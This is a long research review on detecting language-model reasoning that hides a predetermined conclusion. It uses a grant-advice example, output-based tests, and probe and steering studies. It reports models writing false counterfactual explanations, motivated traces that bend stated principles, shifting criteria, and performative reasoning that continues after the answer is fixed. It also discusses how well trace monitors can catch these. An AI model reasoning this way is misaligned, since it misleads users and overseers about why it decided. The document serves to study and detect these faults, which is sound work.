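# Conditional reasoning that hides a fixed conclusion in language models, and how to detect it from outputs

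## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. People ask models for facts and recommendations, and the models often write out some reasoning before answering. This reasoning sometimes takes the form of a conditional framework, which presents a decision as depending on stated conditions, as in "if X, then A; otherwise B." A conditional framework may accurately describe how the decision would have gone in other circumstances, but a model can write an identical framework when it would have made the same decision in all of them.

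Suppose a foundation asks a model for advice on a small charity's grant application, and the model writes, "If the charity supplied audited accounts I would recommend funding; as things stand I recommend declining." The grants officer may well ask the charity for the accounts, since they seem to be a way to change the recommendation. But if the model would have recommended declining even with the accounts in the file, the charity will waste money on an audit, and the officer will be wrong about why the application failed. So it matters what would make the model's sentence true.

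### Effective and ineffective conditions

One could read the sentence as a claim that the missing accounts influenced the model's conclusion, but nobody can verify that from the text alone. One could also read it as a prediction of what the model would do with a different file, which anyone who can run the model again can check.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the conditional as a prediction. They argue that developers should judge language models by how the answers to related inputs fit together, whereas training mostly scores each answer by itself. They class a statement such as "I would refuse this request but not that one" as a self-description, which is consistent only if the model refuses the first request and not the second. They extend the idea to written reasoning, where the test is to write a second prompt that changes the factor presented as decisive and check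 whether the answers to both prompts are the ones the reasoning implied. The grant example needs one file without accounts and one with them, because neither answer alone can confirm the conditional.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, study sentences of this sort, which they call self-generated counterfactual explanations. In their example, a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would need to be different, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at 110. The explanation is valid if the model does predict low risk when given the altered case in a new conversation, where its earlier prediction cannot influence it. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran such checks and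 found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactual reasoning.

A single flip is weak evidence, though, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same file can produce "fund" on one run and "decline" on the next. The useful quantity is therefore a difference between two rates:

P(fund | accounts supplied) − P(fund | accounts not supplied), all else equal.

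A condition is effective if this difference is clearly above zero in the direction the model stated, and ineffective if it is close to zero. For example, if the model recommends funding in 4 of 100 runs without the accounts and 86 of 100 runs with them, the difference is 0.82 and the condition is effective. If the counts are 4 and 5, the difference is 0.01, which chance could easily produce, so the condition is ineffective and the officer's letter served no purpose.

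Counts of 4 and 30 are a more awkward case. The condition is effective because the accounts matter, but the model wrote "I would recommend funding" when it would still decline seven times in ten even with the accounts. Effectiveness is therefore a weaker property than the truth of the sentence.

The words "all else equal" also matter. Charities that supply audited accounts tend to be larger and better staffed than those that do not, so comparing real applications would mix the effect of the accounts with that of everything that goes along with them. The comparison has to use two versions of the same file that differ in only one respect.

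Even if one condition had no effect, something else could still have changed the decision. For example, the model might ignore the accounts but respond strongly to the size of the charity's reserves. A conclusion is predetermined if the reasoning written for it had no real chance of changing it. Showing this takes more evidence than showing that one condition had no effect.

### Post-hoc, unfaithful and motivated reasoning

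A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. When people suspect that a trace is only for show, they may mean any of several faults, and a trace can have one without the others.

It may be post-hoc: written after the conclusion was already settled. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, an early experimental study of the matter from the AI company Anthropic, point out that a trace comes before the answer on the page without necessarily causing it. A trace may also be unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports what actually produced the answer, and Lanham and colleagues say explicitly that neither property settles the other. The grant example shows how. A model might register the missing accounts at once, settle on declining for that reason, and then write the reason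 down, in which case the trace is post-hoc and perfectly accurate. In the other direction, a trace might drive the answer through information hidden in its phrasing, which no human reader would notice. Such a trace is not post-hoc, but it misreports how the model got to its answer. (When Lanham and colleagues had the traces of their 2023 model paraphrased, its performance stayed about the same, which is evidence against hidden phrasing in that model.)

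Papers differ on whether post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. The benchmark *RFEval* (2026) defines faithfulness as stance consistency plus causal influence. Stance consistency means the text argues for a single position all the way through to the answer, and causal influence means that altering the reasoning alters the stance of what follows. A post-hoc trace cannot be faithful under this definition, even if it is accurate. Lanham and colleagues treat "post-hoc" and "unfaithful" as separate ideas, which makes it easier to say what has gone wrong in a given case.

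The idea of motivated reasoning comes from psychology, where the standard account is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular answer, which she calls a directional goal. A directional goal affects belief by biasing the search through memory for facts and rules. The person then uses what they find to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. In one experiment she describes, people led to see introversion as desirable recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives, and recalled them sooner, than people led to prefer extraversion. This feels like an honest look at the evidence because people do not notice that a different goal would have led them to recall different memories.

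*Motivated Thinking*, a handbook chapter by Molden and Higgins on the same literature, describes an experiment by Ditto and colleagues that comes close to an ineffective condition in humans. The experimenters invented an enzyme and told every participant that they had tested positive for it. Half heard that the enzyme was good for their health and half that it was bad. The experimenters also described the test as either slightly unreliable, with 10% false positives, or highly reliable, with 0.05%. Participants with the bad news largely dismissed the unreliable test and rated the reliable one only somewhat higher. Participants with the good news judged the test highly valid at either error rate, though presumably most of them would have agreed, if asked, that an unreliable test deserves less trust.

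Kunda argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a reasonable case for it, a limit that people who borrow the term "motivated reasoning" sometimes forget. When experimenters made introversion attractive to extraverts, the extraverts came to see themselves as somewhat more introverted, but still described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. So motivated reasoning need not end in a predetermined conclusion. A grant adviser who leans against small charities might still recommend one with a strong enough file, and the lean would show in how strong that file had to be.

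Kunda leaves open how motives are represented in the mind, which makes her account easier to apply to a machine. A model's "favoured conclusion" can simply be a tendency it learned in training. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) deliberately trained such tendencies into Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, by rewarding it for one kind of choice, such as taking an immediate payoff over a larger delayed one. Then they gave it written principles that called for the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and less, and in its traces it increasingly twisted or played them down to justify what it had learned to do.

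Howe and Carroll argue that this differs from unfaithfulness, since a trace can faithfully record reasoning that is itself motivated. Suppose the grant adviser that leans against small charities searches a file for weaknesses, finds no audited accounts, gives that great weight and declines. The trace is faithful in that it records each of these steps as it happened. But if the accounts had been there, the same search would have turned up thin reserves or an inexperienced treasurer, and the adviser would still have declined. The trace therefore fails the test of Pres and colleagues, because its remark about what the accounts would have changed is false.

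Deciding early is also different from being closed to argument afterwards. Models sometimes settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on several tasks, including deciding whether a sentence about a historical event contained an anachronism. On that task, a probe (a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations) could predict the final answer before the first word of the trace. It scored at least 0.988 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet when the researchers replaced the trace with one containing a planted mistake, more than half of each model's answers changed. An early decision can therefore still be changed, but because the experiment used flawed arguments, it does not show that the models would have responded sensibly to new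 facts about the case.

### Why an unchanged decision proves nothing by itself

A sceptical officer cannot conclude that the model's weighing of several considerations was a sham just because the model seemed inclined to decline from its first sentence and then did so. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose an honest adviser recommends funding a charity only if the chance that it is sound exceeds 80%, and starts by putting that chance at 50%. Nine in ten sound charities supply audited accounts, and so does one in ten unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, finding accounts in the charity's file would raise the chance to 90%, and the adviser would recommend funding. If the file contains no accounts, the chance falls to 10% and the adviser declines, as it would have before opening the file. If the file also reveals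 unpaid taxes and a departed director, it declines more firmly. The decision never changes because all the evidence happens to count against the charity. The accounts were still an effective condition, but an observer could not tell that from the unchanged decision alone.

If the same adviser starts at 5%, perhaps because the charity has lost two earlier grants, audited accounts would raise the chance to about 32%, well short of 80%. The accounts are then an ineffective condition, even though the adviser's reasoning is honest. But the adviser would be wrong to write that the accounts would have won its recommendation. A difference near zero therefore shows that such a sentence is false, but not whether the reasoning behind it was motivated.

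Psychologists have struggled with a version of this difficulty for decades. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) review it in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, where they call it observational equivalence. People usually already believe what they want to be true, so a biased judgement may come from the belief or the desire, and the judgement alone does not show which. One experiment they describe measured participants' beliefs about whether a policy worked separately from their support for it, and had some participants rate a study's methods without seeing its results. Both belief and desire contributed to the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues concede, however, that measuring both does not separate their effects when someone believes a thing because they want it to be true.

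In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) address the same problem, that rational and motivated learning often look similar, by looking for a point where they should differ. The order in which information arrives should not affect the final beliefs of a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. Order may matter, though, if learning one thing first changes a person's willingness to take in the next. In both cases, the remedy is to vary something and compare the results, because a single path from initial view to conclusion is compatible with too many explanations.

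### Four levels of access

The comparisons an investigator can make depend on what she can get from the model. We can distinguish four levels of access, each requiring more than the one before.

At level 1 she has one text, a recommendation with its trace, and can only read it. A person or model in this role is usually called a monitor. Howe and Carroll had a larger model read traces and score each from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated). A monitor can notice a strained inference or a distorted principle, but it cannot see what the model would have written about the charity that did send its accounts.

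At Level 2, the investigator also has many answers to varied prompts. She can submit the file with and without the accounts as often as she likes, and estimate the difference that defines an effective condition. Mayne and colleagues worked at this level with seven models. In one task, the models predicted from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then changed the case to reverse their own prediction. They succeeded 97% of the time on average when they could make any change, but 36% of the time when asked for the smallest change that would work. The large changes were likely to reverse the prediction but revealed little about the point at which the models' predictions switched.

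At level 3 the investigator can also cut a trace off partway, or edit it, and have the model continue from there. Generating many continuations from the same point, called resampling, shows how often the model reaches each decision. Lanham and colleagues cut traces after every sentence and asked for an answer each time. On three sets of mostly grade-school science questions, the trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, and on a set of algebra problems, more than 60% of the time. These methods require the user to write part of the model's turn, which not every service allows.

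Level 4 gives the investigator the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Cox and colleagues' probes need these activations, and in practice anyone who wants to know what a model had concluded before it started writing needs them too. "Outputs alone" covers levels 1 to 3, where the investigator works only with the model's input and output text. Some questions about predetermined conclusions can't be answered from that text.

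## Ways a stated condition can fail to affect the decision

Audited accounts matter in the way the grant adviser claimed only if the model detects whether they are in the file and acts differently depending on the answer. Either step can fail. A model can also word a condition so that it could never change the decision, or choose a condition to suit a decision it was already likely to make. This section describes six such failures. Each needs its own test, and each has an honest counterpart with similar wording.

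The model states the rule "if X then A, otherwise B," where X is the condition, A is a recommendation to fund, and B is a recommendation to decline.

### Conditions the model never checks

In the simplest case, the model chooses B whatever the file contains. Suppose the charity did send audited accounts, in an annex on page 40, and the model still writes that it is declining because there are none. An officer can catch this false claim by reading the file. If the charity sent no accounts, the claim that there are none happens to be true, and she can't detect the fixed decision until she adds accounts to the file and runs the model again.

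A stated condition can also fail to affect the decision because the model overlooks the evidence that it has been met, not because the model is hiding a fixed conclusion. A model may miss a fact in the middle of a long document, or not recognise accounts under an unfamiliar title, yet give them great weight whenever it notices them. The officer can distinguish oversight from a fixed conclusion by moving the accounts to the first page. Suppose the model recommends funding in 4 of 100 runs with no accounts, 6 of 100 with accounts in the annex, and 81 of 100 with accounts on page one. Then the accounts do affect the model's decision, but it often missed them in the annex. If the last figure is 5 instead, the charity would not have benefited from the model reading the annex more carefully.

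An adviser might also skip the check because another fact already rules the application out, such as the charity working outside the foundation's region. Skipping the check is a sensible way to save effort, but the adviser should then give the region as the reason.

### Thresholds out of reach

A model might write, "I would recommend funding if the charity held reserves equal to ten years of spending." In elementary logic, "if X then A" counts as true whenever X is false. No charity has reserves that large, so the model can reject every charity without contradicting its statement.

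Such a condition can still be effective in the sense defined earlier. If the officer tests the model on an invented file with ten years of reserves, it may recommend funding in 95 of 100 runs. But hardly any real applicants have reserves that large. If one in 1,000 does, the condition changes the overall funding rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, however reliably the model applies it.

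The officer can find the real threshold by writing a series of files with different reserves, such as three months, six months, one year and two years, and seeing where the recommendation switches. She can then compare that point with the reserves of charities the foundation has funded before. Vague thresholds such as "compelling evidence of impact" are harder to test because she has to decide what would count. She could submit the strongest applications in the foundation's archive. If the model declines all of them for lack of compelling evidence, applicants can't meet the threshold in practice.

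A very strict condition may be genuine. A foundation that can fund only one application in 200 should reject nearly all of them. A condition would look suspicious if only some applicants had to meet it. If the model recommends other charities with six months of reserves, ten years is not its actual standard. The participants in the enzyme experiment applied a double standard of this kind.

### Thresholds that move

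Suppose the charity sends its accounts, and the model then writes that it would recommend funding if the accounts covered three years. The charity sends three years of accounts, and the model then requires a reference from an earlier funder. It has replaced "if X₁ then A" with "if X₂ then A", and then with "if X₃ then A". The charity shows each statement to be false by meeting its condition, but by then the model has made a new, untested statement.

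This happens to people too. *Why so Few, Still?*, an article on the careers of women of colour in universities, cites interviews with academic medical staff in which one woman described meeting a requirement and then discovering a new one.

When a model has a moving threshold, its stated reason changes with the file across repeated runs, but its decision stays the same. For example, when a charity's file has no accounts, the model might cite their absence in 90 of 100 runs and recommend funding in 4. When the accounts are included, it might never say they are missing, cite the charity's short track record in 85 runs, and recommend funding in 5. A reader who checked only whether the model had noticed the accounts would wrongly conclude that they affected the decision.

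New documents can reveal new problems. If the accounts show a large deficit, it is reasonable to ask how the charity will cover it, so the accounts in a test file should be clean. The model may also have named only the most obvious of several gaps, when it should have written that accounts were necessary but not sufficient. To check this, the officer can ask for a complete list of requirements at the start, then submit a file that meets all of them. She should submit it in a new conversation, as Mayne and colleagues did with their altered cases. The model will now recommend funding if its earlier answer was only loosely worded, so loose wording does not explain a second refusal that adds another requirement.

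### Branches that lead to the same act

In a rule of the form "if X then A₁, otherwise A₂", the condition X doesn't affect the decision when A₁ and A₂ describe the same act. For example, a model assessing a charity's funding application might write, "If the accounts are satisfactory, I recommend deferring the application until funds allow; otherwise I recommend declining it at this stage." The charity gets no money this year in either case.

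A careful reader can spot this in a single text by writing down what the officer would do in each case. A more elaborate test may miss it. Suppose an investigator runs the model on both versions of the file and counts how many answers contain the word "defer". If she finds it in 90 of 100 runs with accounts and 5 of 100 without, a difference of 0.85, she might conclude that the condition affects the decision, even though no grant is paid in any run. She needs to define the decision as an act and decide how to classify the answers before she runs the model.

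Some arguments are meant to show that the conclusion is the same whether or not a condition holds. An adviser might write, "Whether or not the accounts are clean, the charity works outside our region, so I recommend declining." Decision theorists call this the sure-thing principle: if an option is better whether or not X holds, one can choose it without finding out about X. This adviser openly tells the officer that the accounts are irrelevant, whereas the "defer or decline" version leaves her thinking that they matter. That version could still be honest if deferred applications go to the front of next year's queue, because the two branches would then differ, though only over a longer period than the officer may have had in mind.

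### Weighing with no weights

Models often list considerations on each side and then state a conclusion: "The charity has strong local support and an experienced director. However, it has no audited accounts and its reserves are thin. On balance, I recommend declining."

We can write this as a sum. Let each consideration xᵢ be +1 if it favours funding and −1 if it counts against, and give each a positive weight wᵢ. The adviser recommends funding if

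w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > 0.

If the list has at least one consideration on each side, some weights make the sum positive and others make it negative. The list is therefore consistent with either recommendation, and without the weights, no one can use it to predict what the model would do with a different file. Strictly speaking, the model hasn't stated a condition. The officer supplies one when she assumes that every listed drawback affected the recommendation and that fixing it would help.

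An investigator can estimate the weights by varying the considerations. Four considerations, each favourable or unfavourable, make 16 possible files, and running each file 50 times takes 800 runs. Changing one consideration at a time takes fewer runs but can mislead. Suppose an adviser recommends funding only when all four are favourable, and the investigator starts with a file in which two are. Changing any one leaves one or three favourable, so the adviser declines every time. All four considerations appear to have no effect, even though the adviser would recommend funding a charity that satisfied all of them. It therefore makes sense to start with the file in which all four are favourable. If the model declines that one too, the stated weighing probably did not affect its decision.

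Many good judges cannot put numbers on their reasons, so a lack of stated weights is not a sign of bad faith. But an honest judge's weights should be reasonably stable, so weights estimated from one batch of applications should predict the recommendations in the next. If thin reserves count heavily against small charities but hardly at all against large ones, reserves may matter more for small charities, or the adviser may be adjusting the weights to get the result it prefers.

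### Criteria chosen for the outcome they give

Suppose a grant officer asks a model which of two charities to fund. The large one has audited accounts and the small one has strong local ties. The model recommends the large charity because audited accounts are essential. The officer then swaps the two qualifications, and the model recommends the large charity again, this time because nothing matters more than local ties. The model is picking whichever criterion favors the large charity, although each text presents the criterion as the reason for the recommendation. A reader could not point to an error in either text.

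Psychologists have studied this in people choosing between job candidates. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) uses "casuistry" to mean justifying a biased choice with more acceptable criteria. In one of its six studies, participants played the manager of a construction company filling a senior post. Two of the five candidates stood out, one with more education and the other with more experience. A control group saw only the candidates' initials. The other participants saw names showing that one of the two was a man and the other a woman, and the experimenters varied which had the better education. Participants ranked the candidates and then explained what had mattered most to them.

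| | Initials only | Man has more education | Woman has more education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the more educated candidate | 76% | 75% | 43% |
| Ranked education above experience | 48% | 50% | 22% |

The experimenters assigned the profiles at random, so the bottom row suggests that for at least 28 in every 100 participants, the importance of education depended on who had it. We can't tell which participants these were, because someone who hired the experienced man and wrote that building sites call for experience gave a reason that many people in the control group would have accepted. Payne and Cameron (2015), in *Divided Minds, Divided Morals*, summarise the result by saying that participants appealed to education in every condition except the one where the woman had more of it, when they appealed to experience. But even in the other conditions, only about half of participants put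 education first.

Norton and colleagues used college admissions to test whether participants were knowingly inventing a cover story. They had already found that Princeton undergraduates changed the relative importance of grades and advanced courses in favour of a Black applicant over a White one with the same total test score. In a follow-up, participants did not choose an applicant. They ranked eight admissions criteria by importance after looking at two sample résumés, supposedly provided to illustrate the criteria. One applicant had a grade average of 4.0 and six advanced courses, and the other had a 3.6 and nine advanced courses. When the Black applicant had the better grades, 77% of participants ranked grades above advanced courses, compared with 63% when the White applicant had the better grades. The participants had no choice to defend and did not expect to make one, so a deliberate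 cover story is an unlikely explanation. Payne and Cameron add that in later studies, people who made decisions of this kind had poorer memory of the criteria they had used.

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, found a similar pattern with candidates for police chief. One candidate was well educated and the other was streetwise, and the experimenters varied which was the man and which was the woman. Participants rated the importance of education at 8.27 on an 11-point scale when the male candidate had it and 7.07 when he did not. They even rated having a family as more important when the man had one (6.21 against 5.08). For female candidates, the rating of education did not depend on whether they had it. Participants who considered themselves more objective were more biased.

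The same research also found that the bias disappeared when participants committed to the importance of each criterion before evaluating anyone. This is good evidence that the flexible criteria helped produce the biased choices and did not only justify them afterwards. Committing in advance is not always easy, though. *Why so Few, Still?* points out that search committees often struggle to write down exactly what they are looking for.

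Telling people to be fair apparently isn't enough to make their decisions fair. In *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, participants discriminated by age while maintaining that they had chosen on merit. When the materials included an equal-opportunity statement, they claimed to have relied even more on expertise and even less on age. If a model advising on grants behaved this way, an instruction to ignore a charity's size might remove size from its explanations without changing its recommendations.

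These are laboratory experiments, and the two main ones are two decades old, so the size of the gaps may be different today. They also don't show that language models do the same thing, though there are similarities. Howe and Carroll's model reinterpreted its written principles to suit what it had learned to do, and models sometimes switch arguments between paired questions in a way that keeps their answer fixed. Models are easier to test than people in one respect. A person who has judged one version of the candidates will remember it when she sees the other, so psychologists have to compare groups. An investigator can give both versions to the same model in separate conversations, many times, and count how often the criterion changes to favor the preferred applicant. She can also copy the remedy by having the model rank its criteria before it sees the applications, then checking whether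 it sticks to the ranking.

Honest advisers also revise their criteria when they see real cases. An officer may not realise how much local ties matter until she reads an application from a charity that has them. After that, though, local ties should count in favour of any applicant. An adviser might also sincerely believe that a qualification matters more for one kind of applicant than another, for example that a small charity needs audited accounts and a famous one doesn't. This adviser would also seem to change its criteria after a swap, so the swap alone isn't enough to distinguish it from one whose conclusion was fixed. However, it could have stated its belief in advance, and would apply it to other small and famous charities.

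### A condition that works

Models can follow conditional rules reliably. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied how three small open models do this (two from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family). Each prompt contained a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples and a new number. Accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 100% across the models and the six prompt languages. If the errors are spread evenly, even the lowest figure means that "dog" is about 85 percentage points more common when the number is above 5 than when it is not, which makes the condition highly effective by the definition used here.

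Correct answers alone do not show whether judging the condition and choosing the word are separate steps inside the model. To find out, Thavarasa and Sukumar used activation patching. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own activations. In activation patching, a researcher copies the activations at one layer from one run into another run and sees whether the answer changes. Their base prompt had a number above 5, so the right answer was "dog." They copied activations into it from three other prompts:

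- The same rule with a number that was not above 5. The condition is false and the answer is "cat."
- A swapped rule ("cat" if above 5, otherwise "dog") with a number above 5. The condition is true and the answer is "cat."
- The swapped rule with a number that was not above 5. The condition is false and the answer is "dog."

Under the swapped rule, the same condition leads to a different answer word. If a layer carries the word "cat", copying it from a swapped-rule prompt with a high number should change the base answer to "cat". If the layer carries only the fact that the condition is true, the base answer should stay "dog", because the condition was already true in the base prompt.

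In the middle layers, the answer followed the condition. Across the 18 combinations of model and language, copying from the prompt with the same rule and a false condition changed the answer with a probability of 0.96 to 1.00, while copying from the prompt with the swapped rule and a true condition changed it with a probability of at most 0.02. Seventeen of the combinations met a strict criterion fixed in advance, and the other narrowly missed it. In the smaller Gemma model, working in English, the answer followed the condition up to layer 22 and the word from layer 23 onward. So these models first compute whether the condition holds, then use the result to choose an answer.

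The second step was harder to isolate. Thavarasa and Sukumar found a component of the activations that let them swap "dog" and "cat" perfectly, but it had almost no effect on "fox" and "owl." They found no general-purpose mechanism for choosing a branch, though they tried only certain kinds of search.

The accuracy figures are a poor guide to how often stated conditions affect decisions, because the study included only combinations of model and language with at least 85% accuracy and analysed only items for which the model answered all four prompts correctly. More importantly, the prompt supplied the rule and eight examples of how to apply it, and the models answered without writing any reasoning, whereas the model acting as grant adviser came up with its own rule about audited accounts.

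An investigator can still use this contrast by putting the rule into the prompt, telling the adviser to recommend funding if and only if the file contains audited accounts. If the adviser follows the rule when instructed to, it can find the accounts and act on them. If it then ignores the accounts after stating the same rule unprompted, she can rule out inability as the explanation. In the experiment with the smaller Gemma model, the pattern also held when the researchers replaced the animals with "block" and "allow" or "flag" and "approve", with 98.4% accuracy.

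### Which test can catch which form

An attentive reader with the file can sometimes spot an unchecked condition and usually spot two branches that lead to the same act. Detecting the other failures requires answers to more than one version of the file (level 2).

| Form | Test that can catch it | Result that gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| The model never checks the condition | Compare the text with the file; put the missing item on the first page and rerun | The model still calls the item missing, or declines at the same rate |
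| The threshold is out of reach | Submit a graded series of files, including the strongest real ones | The decision switches only beyond any realistic file, or never |
| The threshold moves | Supply everything the model asked for, in a new conversation | The stated reason changes and the decision does not |
| Both branches lead to the same act | Write down what the reader would do under each branch | The two actions are identical |
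| The model weighs "on balance" with no weights | Change several considerations together, starting with an entirely favourable file | The model declines even the favourable file, or its weights shift from case to case |
| The outcome determines the criterion | Swap qualifications between applicants; have the model rank its criteria first | The criterion follows the preferred applicant, or the model abandons its ranking |

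## Evidence from inside models that decisions can precede reasoning

These tests all compare outputs, so they don't show when the model made its decision. The grant adviser could decide on its recommendation while writing about the accounts or before writing the first word. Researchers with access to a model's activations (level 4) have tried to find out which, mostly by training probes.

### How a probe works

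As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If prompts that the model later answers "yes" tend to produce points in one region and those it answers "no" in another, a simple rule can separate the two groups and predict the model's answers to new prompts.

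The probe that Cox and colleagues used is about as simple as a probe can be. They recorded the activations at the last token before the trace, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They let the model finish 500 training examples per task, sorted the recordings by the answer it eventually gave, and averaged each group. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

w = (average activations before a "yes") − (average activations before a "no").

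To predict the model's answer to a new question, they measured how closely the activations at the same colon aligned with w. They sorted examples by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, so the probe could also predict wrong answers.

A probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. The AUCs were nearly perfect for judging whether social behaviour was acceptable (at least 0.993) and for spotting anachronisms. They were lower for judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible (0.81 to 0.96), and lower again for deciding whether a statement followed from facts about the order of three objects (0.69 to 0.88).

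Written reasoning helped most on that last task. Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models, got 65% of the ordering questions right without written reasoning and 90% with it. On anachronisms it scored 87% without and 88% with. The probes therefore did best where the models hardly needed written reasoning. They did worst on the ordering questions, where the models apparently worked out much of the answer as they wrote.

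### Steering a model to the wrong answer

A barometer predicts storms, but nobody can cause one by moving the needle. In the same way, w might accompany whatever settles the answer without having any influence on it. To find out, Cox and colleagues changed the activations along w and watched what happened to the answer, a technique called steering. At every token after the prompt they added a multiple of w:

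new activations = old activations + αw.

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The researchers took questions a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. The models often changed their answers, which would be unlikely if w were only a by-product.

However, any large change to a model's activations can disrupt it, and a model reduced to guessing on a yes-or-no question will change about half its answers. To control for this, the researchers also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. The share of answers this changed levelled off at around half, but pushing along w was more effective for every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, which the random pushes disrupted less.

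The steered models wrote flawed reasoning before giving their wrong answers. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him seem plausible. Another equated telling on people with whistleblowing and called it commendable. In other traces, the facts were right but the conclusion did not follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on the stall, then judged it implausible that limes were the cheapest.

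These examples are more orderly than most of what the models wrote. A second model classified a random sample of 200 traces. It found that 47 used false claims to build a valid argument for the wrong answer, 40 drew an unsupported conclusion from true claims, and 108 had both false claims and an unsupported conclusion. It wrongly labeled the other five as sound. So less than a quarter of the sample made a coherent case for the imposed answer. The share with both faults tended to grow as the researchers pushed harder. When the second model classified the same traces again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label.

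Steering shows that something along w can change the answer, but not how. The steering continued through the token where the model gave its answer, so it may have acted directly on the choice of "yes" or "no". That can't explain why the text before the answer filled up with false claims. Perhaps steering also changed the facts the model retrieved about Messi, and the answer then followed from the trace in the ordinary way. Cox and colleagues reply that in many cases the answer did not follow from the trace, but steering the choice directly would also produce such cases. They acknowledge that they would need to stop steering before the answer to separate the two effects.

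They also tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI trained to write long reasoning traces before answering. The probes were considerably weaker on this model except on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. They suggest that such reasoning models may do more of their reasoning in the trace.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied decisions about whether to call a tool, such as a function that looks up the weather. On two benchmarks, a probe predicted these decisions with an AUC above 0.9 before the trace began. Steering at the strongest setting reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

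In one example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play music. With steering, it notes the same limitation, then argues that it should set the volume to 100. The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote, so their results have the same ambiguity about where the steering took effect.

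### Traces that continue after the answer is available

A measurement taken before the trace can't show what happens during it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, throughout each trace. They call a trace performative if the model is already strongly confident of its final answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out.

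They gave the models multiple-choice questions with four options and compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace:

- A probe used the activations up to that point. A probe on single tokens barely beat chance, so they trained one that learns which tokens in the trace to give weight to. On R1's answers to the easier questions it was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace.
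- For a forced answer, they cut the trace off and made the same model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google) read the unfinished trace and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text did not yet show one.

The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, and most need only recall. On these, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. The harder questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that tend to take several steps. All three methods did poorly on these at first and improved gradually.

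Boppana and colleagues quantified the contrast by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. A value near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the other method did.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
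| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS. The forced answers involve no training and show the same pattern, which suggests that the difference doesn't arise simply because the probes, trained only on MMLU-Redux, worked less well on unfamiliar science questions. A more serious concern is that the researchers told the monitor to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which probably accounts for some of its delay.

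In one performative trace, R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned over 90% probability to R1's eventual answer before the trace began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. The later text in such traces rarely affects the answer. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens.

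Boppana and colleagues found that R1 wrote phrases such as "wait, that's wrong" less often when it was confident throughout. If these phrases were only a habit picked up in training, one would expect them to appear equally often whether or not the model was confident. The researchers had the monitor mark every step where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These traces had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For backtracking alone, the rates were 0.001 and 0.003. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with rates of 0.053 and 0.096 for all such moments.

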